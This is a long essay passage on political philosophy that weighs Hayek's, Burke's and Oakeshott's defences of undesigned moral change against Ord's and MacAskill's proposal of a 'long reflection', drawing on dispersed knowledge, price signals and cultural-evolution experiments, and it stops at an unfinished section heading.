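# Spontaneous order, tradition and dispersed knowledge as defenses of undesigned value change

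## The proposal to reflect first, and the case for letting values evolve

*Undesigned value change* is change in what people value that results from many separate choices, without anyone planning the outcome. In the sixteenth century, for example, many Europeans thought it right to burn heretics, and hardly anyone thinks so now. That change came from the choices of preachers, printers, rulers and parents, most of whom had more immediate aims. The alternative is *convened reflection*, a deliberate, organized process in which people try to work out what a society, or humanity as a whole, should value.

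Some philosophers think humanity will need organized reflection on a very large scale before it does anything irreversible. An older line of thought, found in Edmund Burke, Friedrich Hayek and Michael Oakeshott, gives reasons to distrust this idea. On this view, inherited norms contain knowledge that no assembly could reconstruct, so it is better for values to keep changing without one. All three thinkers died before the modern proposal appeared. Burke was writing against revolutionaries, and Hayek and Oakeshott largely against planners, so anyone who wants to use their work to answer the philosophers has to adapt arguments made for other purposes.

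### The long reflection

The best-known version of the modern proposal is in the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival. Ord recommends a three-phase strategy. *What is existential security*, a guide to that part of the book, collects the passages that define the first phase.

Existential security is Ord's term for a state in which the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. An existential catastrophe is any event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether by extinction or by irreversible collapse or tyranny. A small constant risk is not good enough. At 1 percent per century, humanity would last 100 centuries on average. If the risk instead falls by a tenth every century, from 1 percent to 0.9, then 0.81, the risks for all future centuries add up to only 10 percent, and the chance of never suffering a catastrophe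 is a little above 90 percent.

The second phase is the long reflection. Once humanity is safe, people take their time to work out which future would be best. *Reading List Preview* (2022), a blogger's notes on the book, quotes the aim in full. Ord hopes for a final answer, meaning the true one if moral questions have true answers, and otherwise the one people would converge on under an ideal process of reflection. If argument cannot resolve some disputes, he would look for the best settlement among the remaining views. In an endnote he considers bargains in which rival worldviews divide up the galaxies. In the third phase, achieving our potential, humanity carries out what it has decided.

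Ord expects ordinary life and progress in most fields to continue during the reflection, and offers the Renaissance as a rough model, in an endnote reproduced in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020). People could act before they finished reflecting, but they would need enough confidence in the broad shape of their aim before each step that could fix a large part of the future, such as a plan for settling other galaxies.

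The Renaissance is an odd model for an organized reflection, since nobody organized it. *Reading List Preview* reasonably asks whether humanity decided on the Renaissance or stumbled into it. If Ord's second phase resembled the Renaissance, much of it would be undesigned, and his proposal would conflict less with Hayek's view. But the philosopher William MacAskill, who developed the idea alongside Ord, has described something closer to a single project. In a 2018 interview that MichaelA excerpts, he imagined perhaps ten billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is of value.

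Other estimates of the time needed run from centuries to a million years. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Long reflection* lists several: Ord suggests centuries or more, Hilary Greaves and colleagues perhaps tens of thousands of years, Wei Dai thousands or millions, and MacAskill, in another 2018 interview, perhaps a million. These are guesses, and they mostly reflect how small a part of the future the time would take up. MacAskill compares 10,000 years, in a future of billions, to the few minutes a person should surely spend thinking before choosing a career. For a future of one billion years, the equivalent is about seven hours in a life of eighty years, but his point still holds. More recently, *For A Deep Reflection* argues for a shorter version, on the grounds that AI might soon do more reflecting in a few years than humans could in a thousand.

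The reason for waiting is that some mistakes about value may be permanent. MacAskill points out that Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious, defended slavery. People today probably hold views that will look as bad to their descendants. Later generations can usually correct such mistakes, but *For A Deep Reflection* suggests that if people had set out for the stars a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery across the galaxy with them. Ord gives the same reason in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, where he says humanity should spend a good while on the question because it may be unable to revise its choices afterwards.

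Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) describes a state from which society can guide itself to a very good future, and MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of that state. The economist Robin Hanson rejects the long reflection outright.

### How values have changed so far

Ord himself thinks undesigned change has gone fairly well. In *The Long Reflection* (2020), an excerpt from his book, he sees a clear decline in persecution and intolerance over the centuries and a marked rise in personal freedom and political equality. In the 80,000 Hours interview he points to a much faster change, in which concern for animals and the environment entered common morality within about a generation. He recalls that ten years after the environmental movement began, every English-speaking country except New Zealand had a minister for the environment.

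People planned many small parts of this change, as when campaigners ran campaigns and legislators drafted bills. The change still counts as undesigned because no one could decide the combined result of all the campaigns, sermons, lawsuits and family arguments. A defender of undesigned change can therefore accept planning by individuals and movements, and need only oppose a plan for the overall result.

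In *Will MacAskill*, a 2022 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised a version of the objection that the record counts against the long reflection. If humanity's present values are the result of good luck, a thousand more years of change might well undo that luck. MacAskill answered that moral progress is not a random walk, because one of the many forces acting on what people believe is what the best arguments support. He thinks this force is weak, and he wants a long reflection so that reason and empathy can have more influence before anyone fixes a set of values in place.

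He also said that if the Nazis had won the war, people would now be congratulating themselves on their moral progress. People judge the history of values by the values that history gave them, which is a problem for anyone who cites the historical record for or against undesigned change. The fact that such change looks good today is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears. It is still some evidence, because some of the gains, such as the end of legal slavery, are gains by the standards of the people who had been enslaved.

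*For A Deep Reflection* briefly argues for more deliberation on the grounds that it would be a strange coincidence if humanity now reflected exactly the right amount before big decisions. Anyone who doubts that more reflection would help should therefore favor less, which few people do. A follower of Hayek can decline to choose between more and less. People may already think enough, or too little, and millions of them could each think more on their own. The Hayekian worries about someone combining that thinking into one answer for everybody. *For A Deep Reflection* opposes leaving any major transformation of the universe to the "accidental and unplanned decisions of private actors", while Hayek trusted decisions of roughly that sort.

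### Three defenders of undesigned change

Hayek (1899–1992), an Austrian-born economist, saw morals, like languages and markets, as a *spontaneous order*, an unplanned but regular pattern that arises from people's separate actions. In a passage reprinted in *The Essential F. A. Hayek*, he argues that each person knows very little, so a free society relies on the independent efforts of many to bring out "what we shall want when we see it". On this view, people cannot fully know in advance what they will want, and knowing that is a large part of what a long reflection would ask of them.

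Edmund Burke (1729–97), an Irish-born member of the British Parliament, attacked the French revolutionaries in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) for remaking their country from abstract principles. He defended tradition, continuity and gradual reform based on practical experience.

Michael Oakeshott (1901–1990), an English philosopher, compared moral conduct to a language, which people learn by speaking it and can't learn from a grammar book alone. He thought that ideals such as freedom or equality are abridgments of earlier ways of living, so a society that tries to guide itself by these ideals loses most of what those ways of living contained.

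Hayek objected to being read as a defender of things as they are, though all three are easy to read that way. In *Why I am Not a Conservative*, he complains that conservatives admire free growth only in the past and lack the courage to welcome "the same undesigned change" in the present. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *On Being A Conservative*, sums up the complaint by calling conservatism, as Hayek saw it, mostly a red light. A liberal, in Hayek's sense of the word, is ready to let change run its course without knowing where it will lead. Hayek did grant that there is a strong case for changing institutions and public policy slowly.

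Burke wanted change too, but of a more cautious kind. In a passage excerpted as *Edmund Burke on the Necessity of a Malleable Government*, he writes that a state without the means of some change lacks the means of its own conservation. His examples are the Restoration of 1660 and the Revolution of 1688, when England had no king and repaired the part of its constitution that had failed while keeping the rest. Assemblies settled both crises, so Burke's objection was to destroying the whole constitution, not to assemblies or deliberate correction as such. Oakeshott thought of reform as following up what a practice already suggests. The word "undesigned" therefore fits Hayek's view best, and Burke's and Oakeshott's only loosely.

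Defenders of undesigned change and advocates of the long reflection also share a fear of lock-in, the point at which one set of values wins and technology makes it permanent. MacAskill, who worries about this, likens the present to China's Hundred Schools of Thought, an age when many philosophies competed and none had yet prevailed. In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, the political philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022) replies that historians also call that age the Warring States period, a time without an empire. He faults MacAskill for neglecting the institutions that prevent empire and keep values plural. Hayek would readily have agreed that such institutions matter. Both camps want to keep the future open, but they disagree about whether humanity should use that time to look for a common answer.

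### The argument in five premises

A *tradition* is a practice, norm or belief that people inherit and mostly follow without working out the reasons afresh. The case for leaving value change undesigned rests on a claim about what traditions contain. None of the three thinkers stated it in quite this form, but it runs as follows:

1. Norms that have lasted a long time store information about how people can live together.
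2. Much of this information is tacit or dispersed, so no body of people could assemble it.
3. Undesigned change uses the information, and convened reflection loses it.
4. The information concerns conditions that still hold.
5. What the norms are adapted to is close to what is worth wanting.

Therefore, value change should stay undesigned.

People who grow old need help from someone who will not cheat them, at a time when they have little to offer in return. A couple who raise children under the norm that grown children look after their aging parents make some provision for this, even if neither has ever thought about the problem. This is roughly what the figure of speech "store information" means in the case of this norm. As premise 1 holds, the norm works for people who could not explain why it works.

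To write the norm down, someone would have to know which sister gets on with the mother, how far the brother can travel, what the neighbors will do unasked, and the same for every other family. This is *dispersed knowledge*, meaning that many people each hold a part of it and no one holds all of it. (Hayek first made the point about market prices.) Some of what matters is *tacit knowledge*, which people show in what they do but can't put into words. A son may know how to help a proud father wash without humiliating him, yet be unable to say how he does it. Premise 2 is that much of what keeps the norm working is knowledge of these two kinds.

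Premise 3 is a comparison, and both halves have to be true. Families try different ways of caring for parents. One pays for a nurse, another takes the flat next door, and a third draws up a rota that soon fails. Others copy what seems to work, so the practice changes in ways that draw on what the people involved know. An assembly on the duties of children would hear testimony and might settle on a principle, such as that children owe care in proportion to their means. The principle would leave out whatever the witnesses could not put into words or did not think to mention. A supporter of the long reflection can accept that changing practice uses this knowledge but deny that reflection would lose it. People who reflect go on living in families, and they could treat what families learn as evidence.

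The fourth premise is about the *selection environment*, the conditions that determine which norms spread and which die out. Suppose the norm took shape where parents had several children living nearby and few people survived long past working age. An only child with two parents in their nineties in another city has inherited the duty without the circumstances that made it bearable. MacAskill rejects the Burkean view on this ground. He told Patel that following inherited belief works well when the environment changes little, but that the world economy now doubles about every twenty years, so people should try to figure things out from first principles. That conclusion does not follow from rapid change, because an outdated norm can still do better than the reasoning that would replace it.

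A norm is "adapted" if it helps itself, or the group that holds it, to persist and spread, but this does not make it morally good. The duty to aging parents may have lasted partly because old men owned the land and could disinherit a disobedient son, while the daily work fell to daughters and daughters-in-law who had little say. Such a norm could be very well adapted and still deprive those women of much of the life they would have chosen. Premise 5 has to rule this out, or at least make it the exception. Without it, the other four premises support only the weaker conclusion that undesigned change is good at producing norms that last.

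## Hayek on dispersed knowledge, from prices to morals

Premise 2, that the knowledge behind a norm is too scattered or too tacit for anyone to assemble, began as a claim about economics. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a government could not run an economy rationally without market prices, and a long dispute followed. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) gave the best-known explanation of why Mises was right. In a single paragraph near the end, Hayek suggested that the same problem arises with language and with most of what people inherit from earlier generations. He tried to develop this suggestion in much of his later work.

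### The argument about prices

Hayek begins with an imaginary planner who knows what everyone wants, what resources exist and every way of using them. For this planner, finding the best use of resources is a problem of logic, and economists have solved it. In their solution, the rate at which people would give up a little of one good for a little of another is the same in every use. Suppose one factory would trade a ton of tin for anything over two tons of zinc, while another would give up to five tons of zinc for a ton of tin. If they swap a ton of tin for three tons of zinc, both gain, so the original allocation was not the best one. The planner has found the best allocation when no such swaps remain.

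No real planner is in this position, because nobody has all the data. Many people each hold a fragment, and the fragments often contradict one another. Hayek therefore thinks the dispute is about who should plan, not whether there should be economic planning, since people in a competitive market also make plans, but separately. The answer depends mainly on which arrangement makes fuller use of what people already know.

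Hayek concedes that well-chosen experts might do best with scientific knowledge, meaning knowledge of general rules, though someone would have to choose the experts. But much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper makes a living by knowing which tramp steamers would otherwise sail half empty. An estate agent knows about opportunities that will be gone next week. Someone in a workshop knows that a machine stands idle part of the time. Almost everyone knows something of this kind that others don't. Hayek argues that others can benefit from it only if they leave the decision to that person or get his active cooperation.

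Why couldn't all these people send what they know to a central office? The office would need it as statistics, and to produce statistics someone has to lump together things that differ in place and quality. A national total for coal is of little help to a foundry that needs a certain grade at a certain siding by Friday. Change makes the difficulty worse. If conditions never altered, planners could work out a good plan once and keep to it. In practice managers adjust every day, as when one supplier fails to deliver and another steps in at once. The totals are much steadier than these details, so economists who look only at totals tend to forget how much adjusting goes on. (Hayek had statistical returns in mind, and a machine that could read everyone's correspondence would be a different case.)

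Leaving decisions to the person on the spot solves only part of the problem, because that person knows little about conditions elsewhere. Hayek's tin example shows how a price makes up for this. Suppose a source of tin disappears, or someone finds a profitable new use for the metal. A few people learn of it and act on it, and the price rises. A canner in another country, who has heard nothing, finds tin more expensive and packs some products in glass instead. Glass then becomes scarcer, so its users economize too, and the adjustment spreads to other substitutes for tin and to the substitutes for those. Tens of thousands of people end up using less tin, and hardly any of them know why. The canner needs to know only how much harder tin has become to get compared with other things.

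Hayek does not say that markets do this perfectly or that the price system is the best possible, and he grants that markets do this less well when prices are rigid. He says that people stumbled on the price system without understanding it, and that nobody has yet designed an alternative that keeps some things even its critics value, such as the freedom to choose one's own work.

### Grown orders and made orders

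In *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1982), first published in three volumes between 1973 and 1979, Hayek uses the Greek word *taxis* for a made order, which somebody arranges, and *cosmos* for a grown, or spontaneous, order. In a passage quoted in the online journal Cato Unbound, he describes made orders as fairly simple, because the maker has to be able to survey them, and as serving some purpose of the maker. A shoe company, for example, has a chart of who reports to whom and exists to sell shoes. The English language is a spontaneous order with no such chart and no purpose of its own, and its structure is more intricate than any grammarian has managed to write down.

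A grown order still depends on rules. Speakers unintentionally produce a language by following roughly the same grammar, and traders produce a market by mostly respecting property and contracts. A grown order can also contain many made ones, as a market contains firms. Hayek therefore accepts organization within a society, but he objects to turning the whole society into one organization with one plan.

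He called the outlook behind such proposals "constructivist rationalism". According to ISI's *Hayek on the Role of Reason in Human Affairs*, an essay from an American conservative institute, constructivists reject tradition, demand a rational justification for every value, tend to look for a designer behind any order they find, and believe that human reason stands apart from society and can design it. Hayek traced the outlook to Descartes, who proposed to reject whatever he had the least ground to doubt. Voltaire applied it to law when he told people who wanted good laws to burn the ones they had and make new ones. Hayek thought constructivism rested on a "synoptic delusion", the fiction that one mind could know all the relevant facts and build a desirable society from them.

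Hayek called reason man's most precious possession, but he argued that people learn to reason within a language and a morality they did not choose. They can criticize one inherited rule in the light of others, but they cannot set aside all the rules at once and start again. The charge of constructivism fits the long reflection only in part. MacAskill wants people to work out their values from first principles, which comes close to the constructivist demand that every value have a rational justification. But the long reflection would be a debate among billions of people rather than the work of one mind, and nobody proposes that they begin by discarding existing laws.

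### From markets to morals

In *The Constitution of Liberty* (2011, first published in 1960), Hayek extends the word "knowledge" to cover habits, skills, emotional attitudes, tools and institutions, all of which he regards as adaptations to past experience. In this sense, a woman who keeps her promises out of habit has knowledge, even if she has never asked why promises matter. Hayek admits that some of these adaptations outlast their usefulness and become obstacles.

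Hayek then distinguishes handing knowledge down over time, as tradition does, from spreading it among people alive at the same moment, as the price of tin does. Most of what he says about morals concerns tradition, but he also describes how new moral practices spread. In his account, nobody can predict who will find a better way of living when conditions change. Others settle on it by imitating people who have done well and by taking guidance from signs, including prices and "expressions of moral or aesthetic esteem", rather than through "common deliberation". Approval and disapproval are the closest he comes to naming a moral counterpart to prices.

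Enforcing moral rules through disapproval also makes them flexible. Hayek thinks many rules work best if people usually follow them but can break them when they think it worth the "odium". A custom can change one household at a time, unlike a law, which a legislature changes for everybody at once. Neighbors who live by partly different rules can then see how each other's rules turn out.

Hayek applies the same reasoning to ends. A new aim starts with a few individuals and may become the aim of most. He says that beliefs are ultimately judged by the decline of the groups that hold "wrong" ones, an early version of his theory of cultural selection. In the same passage he warns that the fact that people's values evolved does not by itself show what they ought to value. He also concedes, in a footnote, that existing morals may contain no answer to a problem for which a valuable answer exists.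 In that case, a reformer would not lose any stored knowledge about that problem by departing from them.

*Law, Legislation and Liberty* repeats the claim on a larger scale. In a passage that Cafe Hayek's *Bonus Quotation of the Day…* (2021) reproduces, Hayek traces the order of a large commercial society to its members' shared opinions about right and wrong. The rules behind that order grew up among people who had little idea what would happen if everyone followed them. But Hayek did not think that all such rules were good, and he headed one part of the book "Why grown law requires correction by legislation". As Econlib's *F.A. Hayek* explains, judges may develop the common law in a direction that favors a ruling elite, and a statute may then be the only practical remedy. The political theorist Barry (1982) also notes that Hayek did not regard a spontaneous order as completely self-correcting.

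In *The Constitution of Liberty*, Hayek goes further and says that a nation may destroy itself by following the teaching of the saintly people it most admires. He sees little danger of this where people are free to live by other ideals, because then only the groups with impractical ideals decline. If everyone has to serve the same ideal, only the decline of the whole nation can show that the ideal was a mistake.

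This condition helps to explain how Hayek could revere inherited rules and also welcome change. In "Why I Am Not a Conservative", the postscript to the same book, he complains that the tug of war between conservatives and progressives affects only the speed of events, when he wanted to change their direction. Where governments had smothered spontaneous change, he favored removing the obstacles, which might require a great deal of new policy. He also wanted people with different moral convictions to be able to live under common rules, so he ruled out coercion in support of moral or religious ideals. And he gave inquiry a good deal of authority over tradition. If a moral belief turns out to rest on a false factual assumption, he says, it would hardly be moral to defend it by refusing to acknowledge the facts.

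However, his confidence that undirected change will turn out well comes mainly from economics. He writes that a liberal assumes the necessary adjustments will somehow come about, "especially in the economic field". His examples are the balances between supply and demand and between exports and imports. Prices do much of the adjusting in both cases, so his confidence about morals needs some other support.

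### What would play the part of a price

A price is a number, so people can compare it with other prices. It can change within hours of news, and someone who ignores it loses money. When a tin shortage raises the price, a canner who keeps using tin as freely as before pays more, whether or not he believes in the shortage.

Suppose people begin to live ten years longer and spend most of those years in poor health. The duty to look after aging parents becomes a much heavier burden on each family. Many families know this from their own case, but there is no equivalent of the rise in the price of tin. A daughter who says she cannot go on may face much the same reproach as her grandmother would have faced when the task lasted two years instead of twelve. The neighbors who reproach her lose little if they are wrong. They blame her for breaking the rule, and how strongly they blame her need not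 depend on how heavy the burden has become.

In a footnote in *Nature as First Custom*, the legal philosopher Gerald Postema distinguishes how prices and social rules carry knowledge. He reads Hayek as treating prices as markers of knowledge that remains scattered among many people, which each trader can adjust to without learning what the others know. Social rules, on this reading, contain knowledge only in the sense that they have survived tests in a wide range of circumstances. Strictly speaking, Postema says, they have not accumulated the wisdom of the ages. A price, on this reading, reflects how scarce something is today, while a norm's survival shows at most that it was good enough for past conditions.

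A follower of Hayek could object that this compares the wrong things. In the 1945 paragraph, Hayek likened inherited rules to the price *system*, which people stumbled on, and not to a particular price, such as today's price of tin. The rules of property and contract do not change daily, and they would be useless if they did, because people rely on them to make plans. This objection rightly explains why a rule that changes slowly can be useful. But the price system is valuable because prices change within it. If moral rules resemble the system, something within them must still change when circumstances do.

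Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, argues that organizations that write software have nothing like prices to convey knowledge that bears on ethics. This knowledge is dispersed in just the way Hayek described. One programmer knows that a cache keeps users' data for 72 hours after they ask for its deletion. Another knows that the payment system rounds in the company's favor in unusual cases. Whether such details matter depends on who uses the software and what the law requires, which other people in the company know. Firms' rough substitutes for prices, such as budgets and performance targets, serve only ordinary efficiency. If a cache keeps data longer than the company promised, no cost shows up, at least until the harm comes out.

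Gogoll's main example is a hypothetical insurer. An engineer knows that the company's software turns customers' addresses into data about their neighborhoods, which correlate strongly with race and income. The actuaries know that the resulting scores affect the price of health and life insurance. The lawyers know that many jurisdictions forbid using race and that stand-ins for race are a legal gray area. The marketing staff know that the company advertises its fairness, and the managers know that it ought to avoid such stand-ins. No one sees that the company may in effect be charging people by race.

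A short formal sketch shows how such knowledge goes missing. For a decision *d*, let R(*d*) be the set of ethically relevant pairs of facts, where each pair joins a fact about how the software works to a fact about how people will use it. Let U(*d*) be the pairs that somebody recognizes and that a colleague then takes seriously enough to act on. The gap is

G(*d*) = 1 − |U(*d*)| / |R(*d*)|.

Gogoll's made-up illustration has ten such pairs of facts. For six of them, at least one person knows both facts. People recognize the importance of three pairs and act on one, so the gap is 0.9. In this model, a pair can affect the decision only if a single person knows both facts. A tin market has no such requirement, because prices bring the closure of a mine and a certain canner's ability to switch to glass to bear on each other even if nobody knows both facts.

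When knowledge is scattered, Hayekians usually advise leaving decisions to the people who have it. Gogoll thinks this fails too. To an engineer the cache is a trade-off between storage cost and performance, and because that description is complete in its own terms, the engineer has no reason to look for another. If an engineer does object, managers may ask for one more measurement, or refer the matter to lawyers who do not understand the software and advise everyone to proceed with caution. Telling staff to report anything of ethical importance does not help, because they would already need to know what is important. Gogoll recommends structured meetings at points of known risk, where people who know different things combine what they know without trying to collect everything. These meetings are convened reflection on a small scale, and in Gogoll's account they make use of dispersed knowledge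 that would otherwise go unused.

The argument concerns firms and is conceptual, though it draws on field studies of software teams. A firm is a made order, where Hayek would not have expected a spontaneous signal. People in society at large are freer than employees to shun one another, leave, or copy whoever seems to be doing well. If anything functions as a price for morals, it is probably some mixture of these responses.

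### Reputation, exit and imitation

The table compares these signals with a price. The entries are rough judgments about typical cases.

| Signal | Speed | Accuracy | Who bears the cost of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Hours or days | Good on scarcity, poor on harm to outsiders | Mostly the buyer or seller who misjudged |
| Reputation | Days, in a small community | Good on who broke a rule, poor on whether the rule still helps | The target of the blame, far more than those who blame |
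| Exit | Months or years | Shows that something is wrong, but seldom which norm | The person who leaves, and those who cannot |
| Imitation of successful people | Years | Poor, since copiers can't tell which habit brought the success | The copiers and their families |
| Imitation of successful groups | Decades or generations | Poorer still, since luck, conquest and geography also matter | Whole groups, including members who objected |

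Reputation looks most like a price, because disapproval varies in strength and people can decide whether to accept it. When unmarried couples in Western countries began to live together openly, each couple who put up with the gossip made it a little easier for the next. Within a few decades the disapproval had almost disappeared in many places, an adjustment that no one planned. But people who expect blame often hide what they do, and others learn nothing from a breach they never hear about, whereas a secret purchase of tin still helps to push up the price. A norm that most people privately find too burdensome can therefore last a long time, because each of them assumes that the others support it.

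Exit is harder to fake than a complaint, and so better evidence of a problem, because someone who leaves a church or a village may give up friends and income. But people who leave reject a whole way of life at once, so those who stay can blame the departure on whichever part of it they already disliked. The people a norm treats worst, such as a daughter with no money of her own, are often the least able to leave. Real markets have a similar fault, since a hungry person with no money has no effect on the price of bread.

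Imitation works well when results are quick and easy to see, as when a farmer notices a neighbor's better crop. The effects of a moral rule may take a generation to appear, and by then much else has changed. A country that copies the customs of a rich neighbor cannot easily tell whether the neighbor grew rich because of its family law or its coal. This is a difficulty for Hayek's theory that groups with better rules displace other groups.

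Prices are imperfect too, so it would be unfair to compare these signals with a perfect price. The price a factory pays for coal can leave out the damage done by its smoke, and speculators can push prices far from anything sensible. But when a price is wrong, someone can often make money by correcting it. Hayek's list of useful people includes the arbitrageur, who narrows the differences between local prices by profiting from them. A trader who believes tin is too cheap can buy some and wait. Someone who believes a norm is harmful seldom has a comparable trade to make. The first people to oppose the burning of heretics had little to gain by saying so, and they risked being burned themselves.

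### What carries over to the two premises

Premise 2 does not depend on finding a moral equivalent of a price. Hayek's reasons for thinking that local knowledge cannot reach a center apply as much to the son who knows how to help his father wash as to the shipper. People in Gogoll's insurance company fail to pool what they know even though they share an employer. The premise is well supported for knowledge of this kind.

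The argument from dispersed knowledge has less support when applied to general moral principles. Hayek conceded that experts may handle general knowledge best, and moral questions differ in how far they depend on circumstances. How much care a particular family owes a particular parent depends on circumstances almost entirely, while whether one person may own another, or whether an animal's pain matters, depends on them very little. An assembly could get these more general questions wrong for many reasons, but seldom because it lacked knowledge of particular circumstances. A long reflection would presumably spend much of its time on such general questions.

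For premise 3, the price system shows that an undesigned process *can* use knowledge that no one has assembled. This is useful because many people doubt the idea until they see an example. But it does not show that moral change is such a process. The signals that guide moral change are slower or less accurate than prices, and people who misjudge a norm can often leave someone else to bear the consequences.

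The other half of premise 3, that convened reflection loses the knowledge, is also unproved. In 1945 Hayek was arguing against a central board that gathers information and then issues orders. In *The Constitution of Liberty* he says he objects to exclusive power to experiment, "power which brooks no alternative", not to experiment or the use of reason. His objection would apply to a long reflection that ended in a plan everyone had to follow, because people could no longer act on what they knew. They still could if it ended in advice that families and countries remained free to ignore.

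## How selection could store knowledge in a norm nobody designed

Moral norms have nothing as quick or accurate as a price to keep them in line with circumstances. Premise 1, that long-lasting norms store information about how people can live together, therefore needs another explanation of how the information got there. Hayek's explanation was selection among groups. Groups happen to follow different norms, those with more useful norms grow or attract imitators, and the norms spread with them without anyone needing to know why they work.

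### Hayek's mechanism

Hayek gave the core of this argument in "The Three Sources of Human Values", a lecture he delivered in London in May 1978 and then published as the epilogue to *Law, Legislation and Liberty*. The first source is instinct, which suited bands of fifteen to forty hunters and gatherers. The second is reason, which has added a thin layer of rules that people adopted on purpose. The third is tradition, which lies between instinct and reason and which Hayek considers the most important.

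In Hayek's account, new rules usually begin as violations of old ones. The first people to barter with outsiders, treat land as their own or lend at interest broke their small band's custom of sharing, and they did it for their own advantage. Sometimes the new practice also helped the group, which then prospered and grew. Hayek suspects that it grew more by attracting outsiders than through extra births. Newcomers had to accept all the group's rules, though few people knew what depended on any particular one. Hayek concludes that early rules of conduct probably contained more "intelligence" than people's thoughts about their surroundings did.

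Individuals pass rules on, but selection depends on what happens when a whole group follows them. Honesty may bankrupt a lone merchant in a town of cheats, but it may enrich a town where all the merchants are honest. In *The Emergence of Hayek's Ideas on Cultural Evolution*, Caldwell (2000) traces this distinction between individual transmission and group selection to an essay Hayek published in 1967. Caldwell thinks Hayek came to rely on group selection because he needed to explain how rules that people dislike and can't justify had survived.

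Hayek admitted that he was reconstructing events that left almost no evidence. He called the method "conjectural history", a phrase from eighteenth-century Scottish philosophers, and defended it by arguing that it helps to know how something could have happened. His account therefore shows that a norm can come to contain knowledge without a designer, but we would need evidence about a particular norm to show that it did.

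A decade later, Hayek restated the theory more combatively in *The Fatal Conceit* (1988). He writes that people dislike the rules of property and trade so much that they can hardly have selected them; rather, "these constraints selected us". But he also says it would be wrong to assume that every evolved rule helps its followers survive, partly because rulers have so often interfered by force. Economic analysis has to show how a given rule helps. In Hayek's view, the history of selection puts the burden of proof on people who want to change an established rule, which is a more modest claim than premise 1.

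Caldwell doubts that anyone will ever settle how much of *The Fatal Conceit* Hayek wrote and how much was written by its editor, the philosopher W. W. Bartley, a student of Karl Popper. He reports that economists who discussed early drafts with Hayek in 1982 doubted that the material would ever make a publishable book. Hayek's health then declined, and Bartley took over much of the work. Some of the book's ideas, such as the claim that morals can't be rationally justified, clearly come from Bartley, though Hayek may have come to share them. The theory of selection doesn't depend on who wrote the book, because its main steps are already in the 1978 lecture.

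### Practices that worked better than anyone could explain

Some cooking practices had benefits that nobody understood. People in Mexico and Central America have long cooked maize with lime or wood ash before grinding it. The alkali releases niacin, a vitamin the body gets very little of from untreated maize. People who live mainly on untreated maize can develop pellagra, a disease that inflames the skin, damages the mind and can kill. Europeans brought maize home but didn't adopt the lime treatment, and pellagra later became common among the poor of northern Italy and then of the American South. Scientists didn't identify the missing vitamin until 1937. Mesoamerican cooks used lime because it loosens the hulls and makes a better dough, and didn't know that it also protected them from disease.

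Cassava is a more striking case because some varieties release cyanide. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, then let the fiber and starch stand for two days before baking them. Boiling alone would remove much of the bitter taste and prevent immediate illness, but the remaining poison can do harm over many years. A cook who skipped the later steps would save a lot of work and might never connect the change with her family's bad health. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* cites Henrich's case as evidence that people can pass on an effective method without knowing the reasons for its steps. It also points out that someone who knows the reasons can better adapt the method when materials or surroundings change.

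Neither case shows how the practice improved in the first place. Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi studied this in a 2019 paper, using students in Lille. Each student had five tries at making a wheel roll faster down a sloping one-meter track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that students could move closer to the hub or the rim. The students formed chains of five, and each student after the first saw the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. Afterwards, each student answered ten questions about which of two wheels would be faster.

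Across fourteen chains, the average speed on a student's last try rose from 123.6 meters per hour for the first students to 145.7 for the fifth. The fastest possible speed was about 154, so the gain was roughly 70 percent of what was possible. Understanding did not improve, with average scores of 4.60 out of 10 for the first students and 4.47 for the fifth.

In another fourteen chains, students could also write a short theory for the next person. The wheel's speed depended on how close the weights were to the hub and on whether their balance gave the wheel a good initial push. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six got one that covered both factors. Those who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other worse, probably because they stopped trying arrangements that would have taught them about the other. An assembly that announced a partly correct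 moral principle might narrow people's experiments in a similar way. In the experiment, though, wheels in these chains improved about as fast as in the others.

Other researchers have challenged the finding about understanding. A team in Lyon pointed out in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* that the test included the answer "no difference", which was never correct. Students who expected each answer to be right about equally often would have lost marks for that reason alone. The team dropped this option, wrote longer tests and found that understanding rose along with speed. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) then ran a version with 90 people in Gothenburg, described in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*. Speeds improved again, and so did the written theories, at least through the fourth person in each chain.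 Scores on the original kind of test were unrelated to speed. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the test was flawed because it asked people to compare finished wheels when they had been practicing how to build them.

In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, the critic Morin adds that learners "do not tinker at random" and that the students avoided plainly bad arrangements. Boyd replies that the evidence still favors culture over individual cleverness. Premise 1 requires only that people can improve a thing they understand partially or wrongly, and all three versions of the experiment are consistent with that. They give much less support to the idea that understanding plays no part.

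### From wheels to morals

Maize, cassava and the wheel improved or stayed good partly because, in all three cases, the results were physical and there were many trials. Cyanide harms a family whatever the family believes about it, and a clock gives everyone the same reading. Households cook every day, and each chain of students had 25 tries.

Some moral norms come fairly close to this. If villagers are expected to help anyone whose barn burns down, more families will get through the winter, and fires are common enough for the results to add up. But a country may change its rules of inheritance only once in several generations, and the effects are slow to appear. There is also no agreed measure of success, because people disagree about what a rule of inheritance is for, whereas the experimenters told the students to aim for speed. Hayek avoids this difficulty by measuring success by growth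 and survival, which leaves open whether the norms that succeed are good ones.

Moral norms also differ from cassava preparation in who benefits. A family that prepares its cassava properly protects itself, even if all its neighbors are careless, whereas a person who obeys a moral norm often gives something up so that others will benefit.

### The free-rider objection

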